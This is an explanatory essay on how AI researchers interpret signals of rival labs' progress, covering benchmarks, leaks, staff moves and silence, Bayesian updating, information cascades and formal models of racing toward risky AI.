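# How AI researchers watch one another for signs of breakthroughs, and what the watching does

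## What researchers watch for, and why

Artificial intelligence researchers watch one another closely for signs of a major advance. Much of what they follow is ordinary output, such as papers, test scores and new products. They also look for indirect signs, such as leaks, remarks by employees, staff moves between companies and sometimes silence. They focus mostly on the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies build and use systems that outsiders cannot examine, so outsiders must partly infer how far the field has advanced.

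A capability signal is anything an outsider can observe and take as evidence of what a laboratory's systems can do. Its strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is if the suspected advance is real than if it is not. Suppose a company's employees post excited messages in nine weeks out of ten when a strong model is on the way, and in eight weeks out of ten when nothing is. The ratio is 9 to 8, so an observer who started at 50 per cent should move only to about 53 per cent. Signals that nobody could produce without the advance are much stronger evidence, so it matters how hard a signal is to send and who can fake it.

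### The main kinds of signal

Benchmark results, meaning scores on standard sets of test problems, come closest to direct evidence of a breakthrough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, gave results for a model that the company had decided not to make generally available. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* compared those results with rivals' scores. On problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 97.6, against 42.3 for Anthropic's previous best model, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.4 by 20 points. Readers could therefore see a huge leap or a narrow lead, depending on which scores they compared.

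High scores are hard to earn honestly, and once a company releases a model, anyone can rerun the tests. If the company withholds the model, outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to report. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for any of its cybersecurity benchmarks. Anthropic did let outside groups, including government organisations, test the withheld model, so invented results are unlikely and selective reporting is the more realistic worry.

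Laboratories also test models in public under false or missing names. In late April 2024 a model labelled "gpt2-chatbot" appeared without explanation on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Two related models followed in May. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, OpenAI researcher William Fedus confirmed that one of them had been a version of the new model. Such a trial costs the company little money and can reveal a good deal about the model, because visitors type their own questions and see real answers, though they have to guess whose model it is. A company can still make its model look better by entering a special version. In April 2025 Meta entered a variant of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which differed from the one it released.

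Programmers usually leave the names of unfinished features in app code by accident, and hobbyists find them by taking apart the software that customers download. In January 2025 the engineer Tibor Blaho found hidden references to "Operator" in OpenAI's Mac application, days before OpenAI launched an agent of that name. A company could easily plant such a string, and a stranger could forge a screenshot of one, but others can open the same file and check. Researchers can learn a name and perhaps a rough date from the string, but almost nothing about how good the system is.

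Researchers can learn more from bigger accidents. In March 2026 a misconfigured website system at Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They included draft announcements of Mythos, and Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a model it considered "a step change". The leak was unintentional, which makes it more credible as a signal. But the drafts were launch copy, written to impress, and it would have been too trusting to read them as a candid internal assessment.

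Hints posted by staff are the easiest signal to produce, and any anonymous account can claim inside knowledge. Axios, in *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums*, described how an OpenAI employee's post about Codex, the company's coding tool, set off guesses about the release date of its Astra model in the summer of 2026, some of them based on numerology. Employees may also gain from excitement about their employer, whose shares they often hold. Some rumours still turn out to be right. Accounts that pass them along also claimed that Anthropic was testing a successor to its Fable 5 model with some customers, and Anthropic did later deploy Fable 5.1. But AI companies regularly replace their models with slightly better ones, so a successor was easy to predict without inside knowledge.

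A job change is hard to fake because the person gives up a good deal to make it, but it is also hard to interpret. Axios, in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, listed several moves from 2026: Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, and Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a start-up she had co-founded. Weng said she left because of her health and because she wanted a more focused job. Days later, the press reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. An observer could take that as a sign that OpenAI's work on the problem was going well, but pay, access to computing power or a preference for old colleagues would also explain the move. A hire is a fairly reliable sign of where a company is putting its effort.

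A sudden stop in publication is the oddest signal, since the evidence is an absence. The classic case is the physicists who stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture and training data, and the company cited competition and safety. A laboratory that stops publishing loses scientific credit and some of its appeal to recruits. But a laboratory with nothing to hide can also stop, and silence is consistent with failure as well as success. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, written in 2024 after OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever left, the essayist Gwern asked what notable ideas the company had published in recent years and suspected that it had lost its touch, though he allowed that Q*, a rumoured project, might be great. OpenAI had in fact not yet published the work that became o1, its first "reasoning" model,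 which it released that September.

People read personal silence in the same way. A 2026 article on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *突发！证明黎曼猜想之后，Anthropic未发布AI模型强到令人恐惧*, relayed a claim by the commentator Andrew Curran that many laboratory insiders he knows had gone quiet since June because they were alarmed by what they saw in internal tests. He may be right, but a stricter rule on leaks would produce the same silence.

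### The internal-public gap

Watchers put up with such poor evidence because of the internal-public gap, the difference between what a laboratory's unreleased systems can do and what its released ones can do. Some gap is unavoidable because companies have to test models before selling them. They also hold back models that cost too much to run or look dangerous. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds a reason for outsiders to care even if every released product is harmless: companies use their best systems to speed up their own research, so decisions hidden from outsiders affect what is released later and when.

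The delay has varied a lot. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck put it at about seven months for GPT-4, counting from the end of pretraining (the first and largest phase of training), and ten months for o1. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and published its test results six weeks later, though most people still could not use the model.

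In his spring 2026 post, Buck also estimates the insider's advantage in months. He compared a job at a frontier laboratory, with all the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. He judged them equally useful at *n* = 2.5, and company staff he asked gave a similar median. He calls this a guess. He has many friends in the industry, so a reader who relies on newspapers is further behind than he is. The estimate also measures information useful for AI safety, so a company could have a much stronger model in-house without the number changing much.

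The best figure for the gap in capability itself comes from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which disclosed an unreleased "Model 2". Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on CoBench, one of Anthropic's own tests, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, the company's strongest announced model. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quoted the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", with a smaller jump than the one to Mythos Preview. The gap is therefore real but moderate. Gizchina presented Model 2 as Anthropic's next flagship, already in use internally, although Anthropic had told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it was one of many exploratory versions the company trains and does not intend to release.

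Reports had become more dramatic by late November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who told her that both companies held unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Her sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but some public evidence supports their account. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The gap between unreleased and public models has probably widened since the spring, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

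Buck had expected something like this. In his account, competition forces companies to release quickly, and the pressure eases once one of them is confidently ahead. Other researchers also expect more secrecy. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question thought laboratories would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. Some named forces that work against secrecy, including insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting, which also produce many of the signals researchers watch for.

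### Why rivals watch at all

Scientists watched their rivals long before there was any AI industry. The American sociologist Robert Merton explained why in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). He argued that science rewards its workers mainly with recognition, which goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Quarrels over priority therefore come from the reward system and would arise even among modest people. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he added that several people normally make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases. Merton observed that scientists seem to know this, since they hurry into print for fear that someone else will publish first.

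Together, the two papers make watching look sensible. If a problem is ready to be solved, somebody else is probably working on it, and a researcher who is scooped, meaning that someone else publishes the result first, loses most of the credit. AI has multiples too. In 2022 DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them.

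Researchers have much more at stake than credit, because companies offer the leading ones enormous pay and some want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock-market listing. Some also fear that they will lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the research, which gives them a personal reason to care how fast the field is moving.

People also carry information between companies. Axios described the frontier companies as a connected ecosystem whose members hire from the same small pool, invest in one another and rent the same computers. Buck often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, and he thinks some companies track rumours about their competitors rather well. But he has heard that OpenAI, while keeping quiet about its training method for reasoning models, wrongly assumed that its rivals already had it.

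Another reason to watch is the belief that whoever succeeds first may gain a lasting lead. The usual argument is that a company whose AI systems can do AI research will improve them faster, use the better systems to improve faster still, and leave everyone else behind. If that is right, a few months' warning could be worth almost any effort. The record so far gives the argument limited support. Buck judges that OpenAI's lead after ChatGPT has shrunk considerably, and models that anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones. But OpenAI's lead shrank before AI research had reached the stage of automation the argument is about, so the record can't settle whether the argument is right.

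### Two claims to test

Watching helps security teams and safety researchers prepare for new systems. The leaked Mythos drafts described a plan to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic's 'Claude Mythos'*. Security teams have good reason to take such a warning seriously. Safety researchers need to know what kind of system they will face next, or they may spend months on a problem that has already changed. Watching can also help rivals exercise restraint. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

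Critics of the practice make two claims. The first is that people who follow rivals' signals come to feel more time pressure than the facts warrant. Evidence for this would include experiments in which people take more risks after seeing a competitor's progress, even though the extra risk doesn't improve their prospects, and cases in which a company rushed or cut testing because of a rival that turned out not to be close. The claim is weaker if progress keeps arriving sooner than watchers expected, or if those who reacted early prove to have been right to do so. It is fair to judge reactions by what people could have known at the time, since a false alarm may still have been a reasonable response to the evidence.

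The second claim is that watching distorts judgement about where the field is heading. Researchers' opinions would support this claim if they agreed more closely than the independent evidence behind them justifies, or if their forecasts moved on a rumour and didn't move back when the rumour proved false. It would count against the claim if close watchers forecast better than people who ignore the signals. If experts keep predicting slower progress than occurs, that seriously weakens the claim about urgency. It weakens the claim about judgement much less, because a group whose members copy one another's opinions can agree on a date that is too late as easily as on one that is too early.

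## How sensible people can be misled by one another's signals

Careful people can badly misjudge a rival's progress even when nobody lies to them. Some of the errors come from bad arithmetic, which anyone can learn to avoid. Others arise even when each person reasons correctly from what they can see, so even clever, calm AI researchers would make them.

### What one hint is worth

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A belief of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To take account of a new signal, an observer multiplies the odds by the signal's likelihood ratio.

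Suppose staff at a laboratory post excited hints in 80 per cent of the months when it has made a real advance, and in 40 per cent of the months when it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a hint doubles the odds of an advance. An observer who had put the chance at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) should raise it to about 18 per cent (2 to 9). The rumour deserves a little more attention than before, but it is still probably false.

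The result depends as much on the 40 per cent as on the 80, and outsiders seldom know how often staff post such hints when nothing has happened. If the figure were 10 per cent instead of 40, the same hint would raise the observer's estimate to 47 per cent. The only way to find out the real figure is to record every hint and check later what came of it, including the hints everyone has forgotten.

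### Counting one source five times

When reports are independent, the observer multiplies their ratios together. If the observer starts with a belief of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, five reports with a ratio of 3 each multiply those odds by 243. The odds become 243 to 9, or about 96 per cent.

Now suppose the five reports are a newsletter, a podcast and three posts, all based on one employee's remark at a party. They are only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 3 to 9 and the correct probability is 25 per cent. If the reports came from two independent employees, it would be 50 per cent.

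*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the economics of learning from others, calls this mistake correlation neglect and attributes it to limited attention, since avoiding it means working out whom each speaker had already heard from. The mistake also gives extra weight to well-connected people, because their opinions reach the same listener by several routes. Readers often can't trace rumours about AI companies to their origin, because journalists protect their sources and employees hide their names. Reports from two dozen anonymous insiders that an unreleased model was powerful would be very strong evidence if each insider had tested it, but little better than one report if they had all heard the same rumour in the canteen.

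### How a cascade forms

A more stubborn problem arises when people can see what others decided but not why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that they may then rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those before them. In such a run of copying, called an information cascade, further agreement adds no new evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reached much the same result.

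To apply the model to AI, suppose a rumour spreads that a rival has found a better training method. Research leads at other companies decide, one after another, whether to switch their teams to it. Before any trials, the method is as likely to work as not. Each lead has run a small private trial, which has a 70 per cent chance of giving the right answer. Each can see what the earlier leads chose but not their trial results, and a lead who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

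The first lead has no other evidence and follows the trial. The second can therefore work out what the first trial showed. If the second trial agrees with it, the second lead makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and the second lead tosses the coin.

Suppose the first two leads have both switched. That happens 59.5 per cent of the time if the method works and 19.5 per cent of the time if it doesn't, so the third lead starts from odds of about 3 to 1 in the method's favour. If the third lead's own trial fails, that is evidence of 7 to 3 against the method, which still leaves a 57 per cent chance that it works. The third lead therefore switches whatever the trial shows. The fourth lead learns nothing from that choice, faces the same odds and switches too, as does everybody after. Two refusals at the start produce a run of refusals in the same way.

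The same steps give the chance of a wrong cascade. Suppose the method works. The first lead refuses if the first trial misleads, which has probability 0.3. The second lead then also refuses if the second trial misleads (0.3), or if it is right but the coin falls the wrong way (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), which makes 0.65 in total. After two people, a wrong cascade has therefore started in 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5 per cent of cases, and a right one in 59.5 per cent. In the other 21 per cent the first two leads disagree, their choices cancel, and the third starts afresh with the same chances. In the long run, the share of wrong cascades is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent. After ten people, only about one queue in 2,500 has no cascade.

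A single lead who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a thousand people watching one another would do only slightly better. If eleven people each wrote down an answer before talking and then took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time.

The long-run error rate depends on the details of the model. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) describes a version in which undecided people follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, which lowers the rate to about 15.5 per cent. A slightly better-informed first person can raise it. If that person's evidence is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 per cent of the time, the second person defers at once, as does everyone after them, and the whole field is wrong 29 per cent of the time.

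| Who decides | Chance of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 30% |
| Everyone follows a slightly better-informed leader | 29% |
| Cascade, undecided people toss a coin | 25% |
| Cascade, undecided people follow their own evidence | 15.5% |
| Majority of eleven independent people | 8% |

People can follow a shared public signal just as they follow a leader. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models people who judge a claim after seeing an AI system's verdict on it. If the verdict is at least as accurate as their private impressions, everyone follows it, starting with the first person, so the crowd is right only when the AI is right. A prominent insider's opinion or a widely quoted benchmark score could have the same effect on researchers.

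The problem gets worse when checking costs something. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if a private trial has any cost, the second person won't run one, because even a contrary result would only leave that person undecided and so could not improve the choice. Everyone in the queue then follows the first person's trial, and they are all wrong 30 per cent of the time. Trying out a rival's rumoured method takes computing power and staff time, so this version is probably closer to how AI companies work than the basic model, in which trials are free.

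### How firmly a crowd should believe

Someone who understands the cascade should be about 75 per cent confident that the crowd is right, whether it has three members or three thousand. Someone who mistakes ten switches for ten independent trials would be 99.98 per cent confident. Copying and double counting thus reinforce each other, because people who copy create agreement that people who double count mistake for proof.

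New evidence can easily break a cascade among people who reason correctly, because everyone in it knows how little it rests on. One piece of public evidence slightly weaker than a single private trial can be enough to make the next person consult their own trial again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private signals are right 75 per cent of the time and there is no public information, 81 per cent of cascades end up correct. An average of one public release per thousand people raises that to 86 per cent, and ten per thousand raise it to 98 per cent. Among people who double count, by contrast, confidence can grow with every new follower until ordinary evidence no longer shifts it. So if researchers' forecasts jump on a rumour and stay there after it has failed, a simple cascade can't be the whole explanation.

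### Successes that people announce and failures that they don't

Much of the evidence that reaches AI researchers is filtered as well as noisy. The mathematician Terence Tao has described a "strong reporting bias against disclosing negative results" when people try AI tools on open problems. Companies and individuals gain little by reporting failures, and few people pass such reports on.

People who hear only of an AI system's successes will overestimate how often it succeeds. One checked success shows that a system can sometimes do something, but not how often. In early 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a new proof, found with an OpenAI model, for one of the many problems left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tao confirmed that the proof was rather different from earlier ones. Yet a database of attempts on such problems showed a success rate of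 1 to 2 per cent. That rate doesn't predict how later models will perform, but hearing only of successes would mislead people about any model.

Another invented example shows how much the filter can weaken evidence. Suppose an ordinary model passes a test by luck one time in 20, while a much better model passes nine times in ten. A pass on a single attempt has a likelihood ratio of 18, so it should raise an observer's belief that the model is the better one from 10 per cent to 67. But if the company made 20 attempts and would have announced any pass, an ordinary model would produce an announcement 64 per cent of the time, and the better model almost always. The ratio then falls to about 1.6, and the belief should rise only to 15 per cent.

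Chatbot Arena is a site that ranks AI models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of favoured companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Every score depends partly on luck, so the highest of several tends to overstate how good the model is. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. Trials on the real site confirmed that entering several versions raised the top score even when the models were identical or nearly so.

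Researchers can count the companies that adopt a new method, but they rarely hear about those that tried it and dropped it. According to the 2021 survey, if people see only the adoptions and don't know how many others had the chance to adopt, a cascade can form in favour of the method but not against it. People who know roughly how long the method has been around can judge it better, because they can take a small number of adopters as a sign that others considered it and declined.

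### What silence is evidence of

Observers need to update on silence in the same way as on hints. In the opening example, staff stay quiet in 20 per cent of months with a real advance and in 60 per cent of months without one. A quiet month therefore divides the odds of an advance by three, which lowers a probability of 10 per cent to under 4 per cent. An observer who raises their estimate after every hint but never lowers it after a quiet month will become more and more convinced, whether or not the laboratory has made an advance.

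Hints and their absence can't both be signs of a breakthrough. An observer can consistently treat both excitement and unusual silence as suspicious, but only if ordinary chatter counts as evidence against an advance. Andrew Curran's claim that insiders have gone quiet out of alarm is worth testing by asking whether he would have become less worried if they had kept chatting as usual.

A company's silence is evidence of a major advance only if companies that have made one are more likely to stay silent than companies that haven't. This may not be true even when successful companies have good reasons for secrecy. Suppose a company with a major advance says nothing 60 per cent of the time, and a company with nothing to report says nothing 90 per cent of the time. Silence is then mild evidence against an advance, and an observer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of one should lower that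 to about 7 per cent. A sudden stop by people who normally publish might be evidence for an advance, if few other things would make them stop.

A classic argument in economics for assuming the worst about silence goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The seller of the best product will disclose its quality. The seller of the next best then has to disclose as well, or buyers will group it with everything worse, and so on until only the worst stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. Senders did reveal good news and withhold bad news, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. AI researchers get slow feedback, since they may wait months to learn what a company was holding back, if they ever do.

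When the launch material for a new model leaves out a figure, a reader may reasonably suspect that the figure was poor, because the company would lose almost nothing by disclosing it, although it may never have measured it. Observers should infer very little from a company's silence about unreleased research. Announcing a new training method tells rivals where to look, so a company may have most reason to hide its best results.

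Inaction can mislead in a similar way when people choose when to act. The 2021 survey describes a model in which everyone else waits for the best-informed person to act and then follows at once. To an outsider, the long quiet spell followed by a rush looks as if many people had found something out at the same time, although in the model only one of them had.

### How AI researchers differ from people in a queue

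The biggest difference is that researchers can share reasons as well as conclusions. If everyone in the queue could see all the earlier trial results, evidence would accumulate and later people would almost certainly get the right answer. AI researchers publish papers, release code and argue in public, so cascades should be a much smaller problem for published methods.

Wrong cascades remain a problem where people can't easily share their reasons. In one example in the survey, wrong cascades still occur, and can last for ever, even though each person learns the previous person's private evidence as well as everyone's choices. They also remain possible if asking others for their reasons takes even a little effort. Employees bound by confidentiality can often say "take this seriously" but not why. The model therefore fits rumours about secret systems better than it fits debates about published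 work.

Researchers can also give a probability or move a tenth of a team instead of choosing yes or no, and finely graded choices reveal more about the evidence behind them. But a few extra options may not be enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with three answers (no, halfway and yes), in which the penalty for a mistake is the square of its size. With evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, a firm answer has an expected penalty of 0.3 and the halfway answer 0.25. The first person therefore chooses halfway, much like a researcher who calls every rumour "plausible". This reveals nothing about their evidence, so everyone after them chooses halfway too. With five options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

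Cascades also break down when some people get decisive evidence. If private evidence can sometimes be arbitrarily strong, the crowd eventually learns the truth, though perhaps slowly. In AI, a release often provides that evidence, because outsiders can then test the model. Errors about a model should therefore be short-lived once it is released, but they can persist if the company never releases it. Researchers who ignore the rumours and run their own tests, or who trust their own results too much, also help, because their choices give everyone else new evidence.

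Other differences make the real situation worse than the model. The people in the queue want only to be right, and nobody is trying to fool them, but AI companies have products to sell. A company may also copy a rival it doubts because it fears being left behind if the rival is right.

### Too little urgency as well as too much

In the basic model, the method is as likely to work as not, and cascades of adoption and refusal are equally common, so the model doesn't favour alarm. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper that two journals have rejected. If the third journal's referee knows this, the paper may be rejected again however good it is. They also suggest that there was a cascade of refusal among Iowa farmers, who between 1928 and 1941 took nine years on average to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it. But the farmers may have had other reasons to wait, such as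 the price of the seed.

The direction of a cascade depends partly on what people stand to lose. If missing a real breakthrough would be three times as bad for a company as a false alarm, the company should react whenever it thinks the chance of a breakthrough is above 25 per cent. Suppose it starts at 50 per cent and a negative result from its own trial lowers its estimate to 30 per cent. It still reacts. Every company in the same position will react from the start, whatever its trial shows. Each company's choice may be sensible given the stakes, but an observer who sees them all rush learns nothing about whether the rumour is true.

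Starting beliefs can also hold researchers back just as strongly. Suppose they initially give a rumoured breakthrough a 10 per cent chance of being real. One positive trial raises that only to 21 per cent, which is too low for even the nervous company to act on. Everyone carries on as before, and seeing the others do the same gives no one a reason to reconsider. If ten of them had each had a positive trial, their combined evidence would put the chance above 99 per cent, but they would know this only if they compared results.

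## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous? The formal models

Even accurate information about rivals may lead competitors to take more risks. Economists and political scientists have studied this with race models, in which competitors trade off safety against speed. In some of these models, more information makes a disaster more likely, while in others it allows competitors to hold back.

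### A race in which ignorance is safest

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

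The winner's system works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level; otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this under three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, each team knows only its own, or all teams know everybody's. A case with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 shows how the conditions differ.

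Suppose first that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and both choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by half that amount. A win is worth *s*, so the team gains *s*/2 for each unit of safety it cuts. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier, so it also loses 1/2 per unit. Since *s* can't be more than 1, the gain never exceeds the loss. Both teams stay completely safe and there is no disaster.

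When each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's, each team's score in equilibrium is half its capability. The rival's score is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a team that aims for a score of *k* wins with probability *k*. It has *x* − *k* left for safety, so it does best by maximising *k*(*x* − *k*), which means setting *k* at half of *x*. Its safety level is therefore also half its capability, and weaker teams take greater risks. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

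If both capabilities are public, the leader has to beat the highest score its rival could reach by dropping every precaution. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. The chance of disaster, averaged over all possible leads, is 42 per cent.

The average combines two opposite effects, because openness raises the risk when the race is close and lowers it when one team is far ahead. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.9, so the risk is 10 per cent. If it can also see its rival's capability, it cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2, a leader that can't see its rival's capability runs a 40 per cent risk, and one that can see it runs none.

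With *n* teams, the winner's safety level is μ/(*en*) when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) when each team knows only its own capability, and its lead divided by *e* when every team knows every team's capability. The safety level cannot exceed 1. These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
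|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but either of the last two columns can be safer than the other. A very risky win requires every team to be weak when teams know only their own capability, but only requires the top two to be close when capabilities are public. As μ grows and skill matters more than cutting corners, the first situation becomes rare much faster than the second, so secrecy becomes safer than publicity. With a low μ and moderate enmity, publicity is safer.

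The comparison between secrecy and publicity is probably the more useful one for AI, since it is odd to assume that a company knows nothing about its own ability. Armstrong and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that AI teams know their resources but not how hard the problem is or which approach will work. This argument was more persuasive in 2013 than it is today, because companies now have working systems and can measure their progress.

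The model supports the claim that watching rivals can make a race more dangerous. It doesn't show that watchers feel more urgency than the facts warrant, though people sometimes take that from it. Nobody in the model misjudges anything, so a leader that cuts its precautions when it sees a close rival is responding correctly to a real threat.

### What luck changes

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, and *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its competitors are states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the structure is otherwise much the same. A competitor with a higher score is more likely to win, but not certain to, and a number called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and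 a 99 per cent chance when it is 50.

When luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner, competitors are more careful, because cutting safety improves their chances less. In a close race with public capabilities, both sides cut precautions if a tiny advantage would decide the winner. As luck matters more, they quickly become safer, whereas competitors who can't see each other's capabilities change their behaviour more slowly. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness is above about 6, which means that a lead of 0.1 gives at least a 65 per cent chance of winning.

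Even there, the extra danger from openness can't stay large. With that example's values, Armstrong's formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49.5 per cent with or without public information. One result from the earlier model still holds: competitors who don't know anyone's ability, including their own, are always at least as safe as those who know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows how to build a technology and high when it is a new version of something that already works. If so, a rumour about an untested idea should encourage less corner-cutting than a benchmark score showing that a rival is just behind with a similar model. AI research includes both kinds of work, so its decisiveness varies.

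### Seeing a rival stop

In both models, competitors choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to what the others did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow responses in *Racing to Ruin*. They begin with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. They ask what would make that possible.

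In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can permanently wipe out both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the risk of disaster at any given moment, stays level or rises as the more advanced firm's technology improves. If both firms stop before a disaster, the danger ends and they keep earning profits.

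A firm that is level with its rival has reason to continue as long as the percentage rate at which further development would raise its profits, if its rival stayed where it was, is higher than the hazard. The technology can go no further than the point where the hazard equals that rate, provided that each firm sees at once when the other stops.

To see why, suppose both firms have reached the ceiling. If one stops, the other no longer gains enough from continuing alone to justify the risk, so it stops too. Each firm can therefore get both to stop by stopping first, and at that point it prefers this to going on. Both know this, so neither goes past the ceiling. There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. Every equilibrium lies between the floor and the ceiling.

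Numbers can illustrate one of the paper's examples, in which each firm earns a share of a market. The value of the market to a firm grows at a rate of 30 per cent a year as its technology improves. A firm that pulls ahead of an equal rival also gains market share, which adds another 50 percentage points to the growth rate. The profit rate for two equal firms is therefore 0.8 a year. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40 per cent a year, so it is 0.2e^(0.4*t*) after *t* years. It reaches 0.8 when *t* = ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.47 years, which is the ceiling. The floor, found in the same way for a firm whose rival never started, is about 1.91 years.

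The chance of disaster is 44 per cent by the time the firms reach the floor and 78 per cent by the time they reach the ceiling. If they could sign a binding contract, they would ignore gains in market share, which cancel out when both advance, and stop when the hazard reached 0.3. That would take about one year and carry a 22 per cent chance of disaster. Perfect observation prevents an endless race in this example, but the firms still go much further than they would jointly choose. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, where one firm is assigned to stop first, both firms go to the ceiling.

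### When the news is slow or trust is low

If a firm's decision to stop takes time to become known, its rival keeps developing in the meantime, which puts the rival ahead and prolongs the hazard. When the average delay is long enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. When the delay is shorter, and some further conditions on profits and risk hold, every equilibrium ends in a stop. But each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may go past the ceiling while they wait. As the delay shrinks, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

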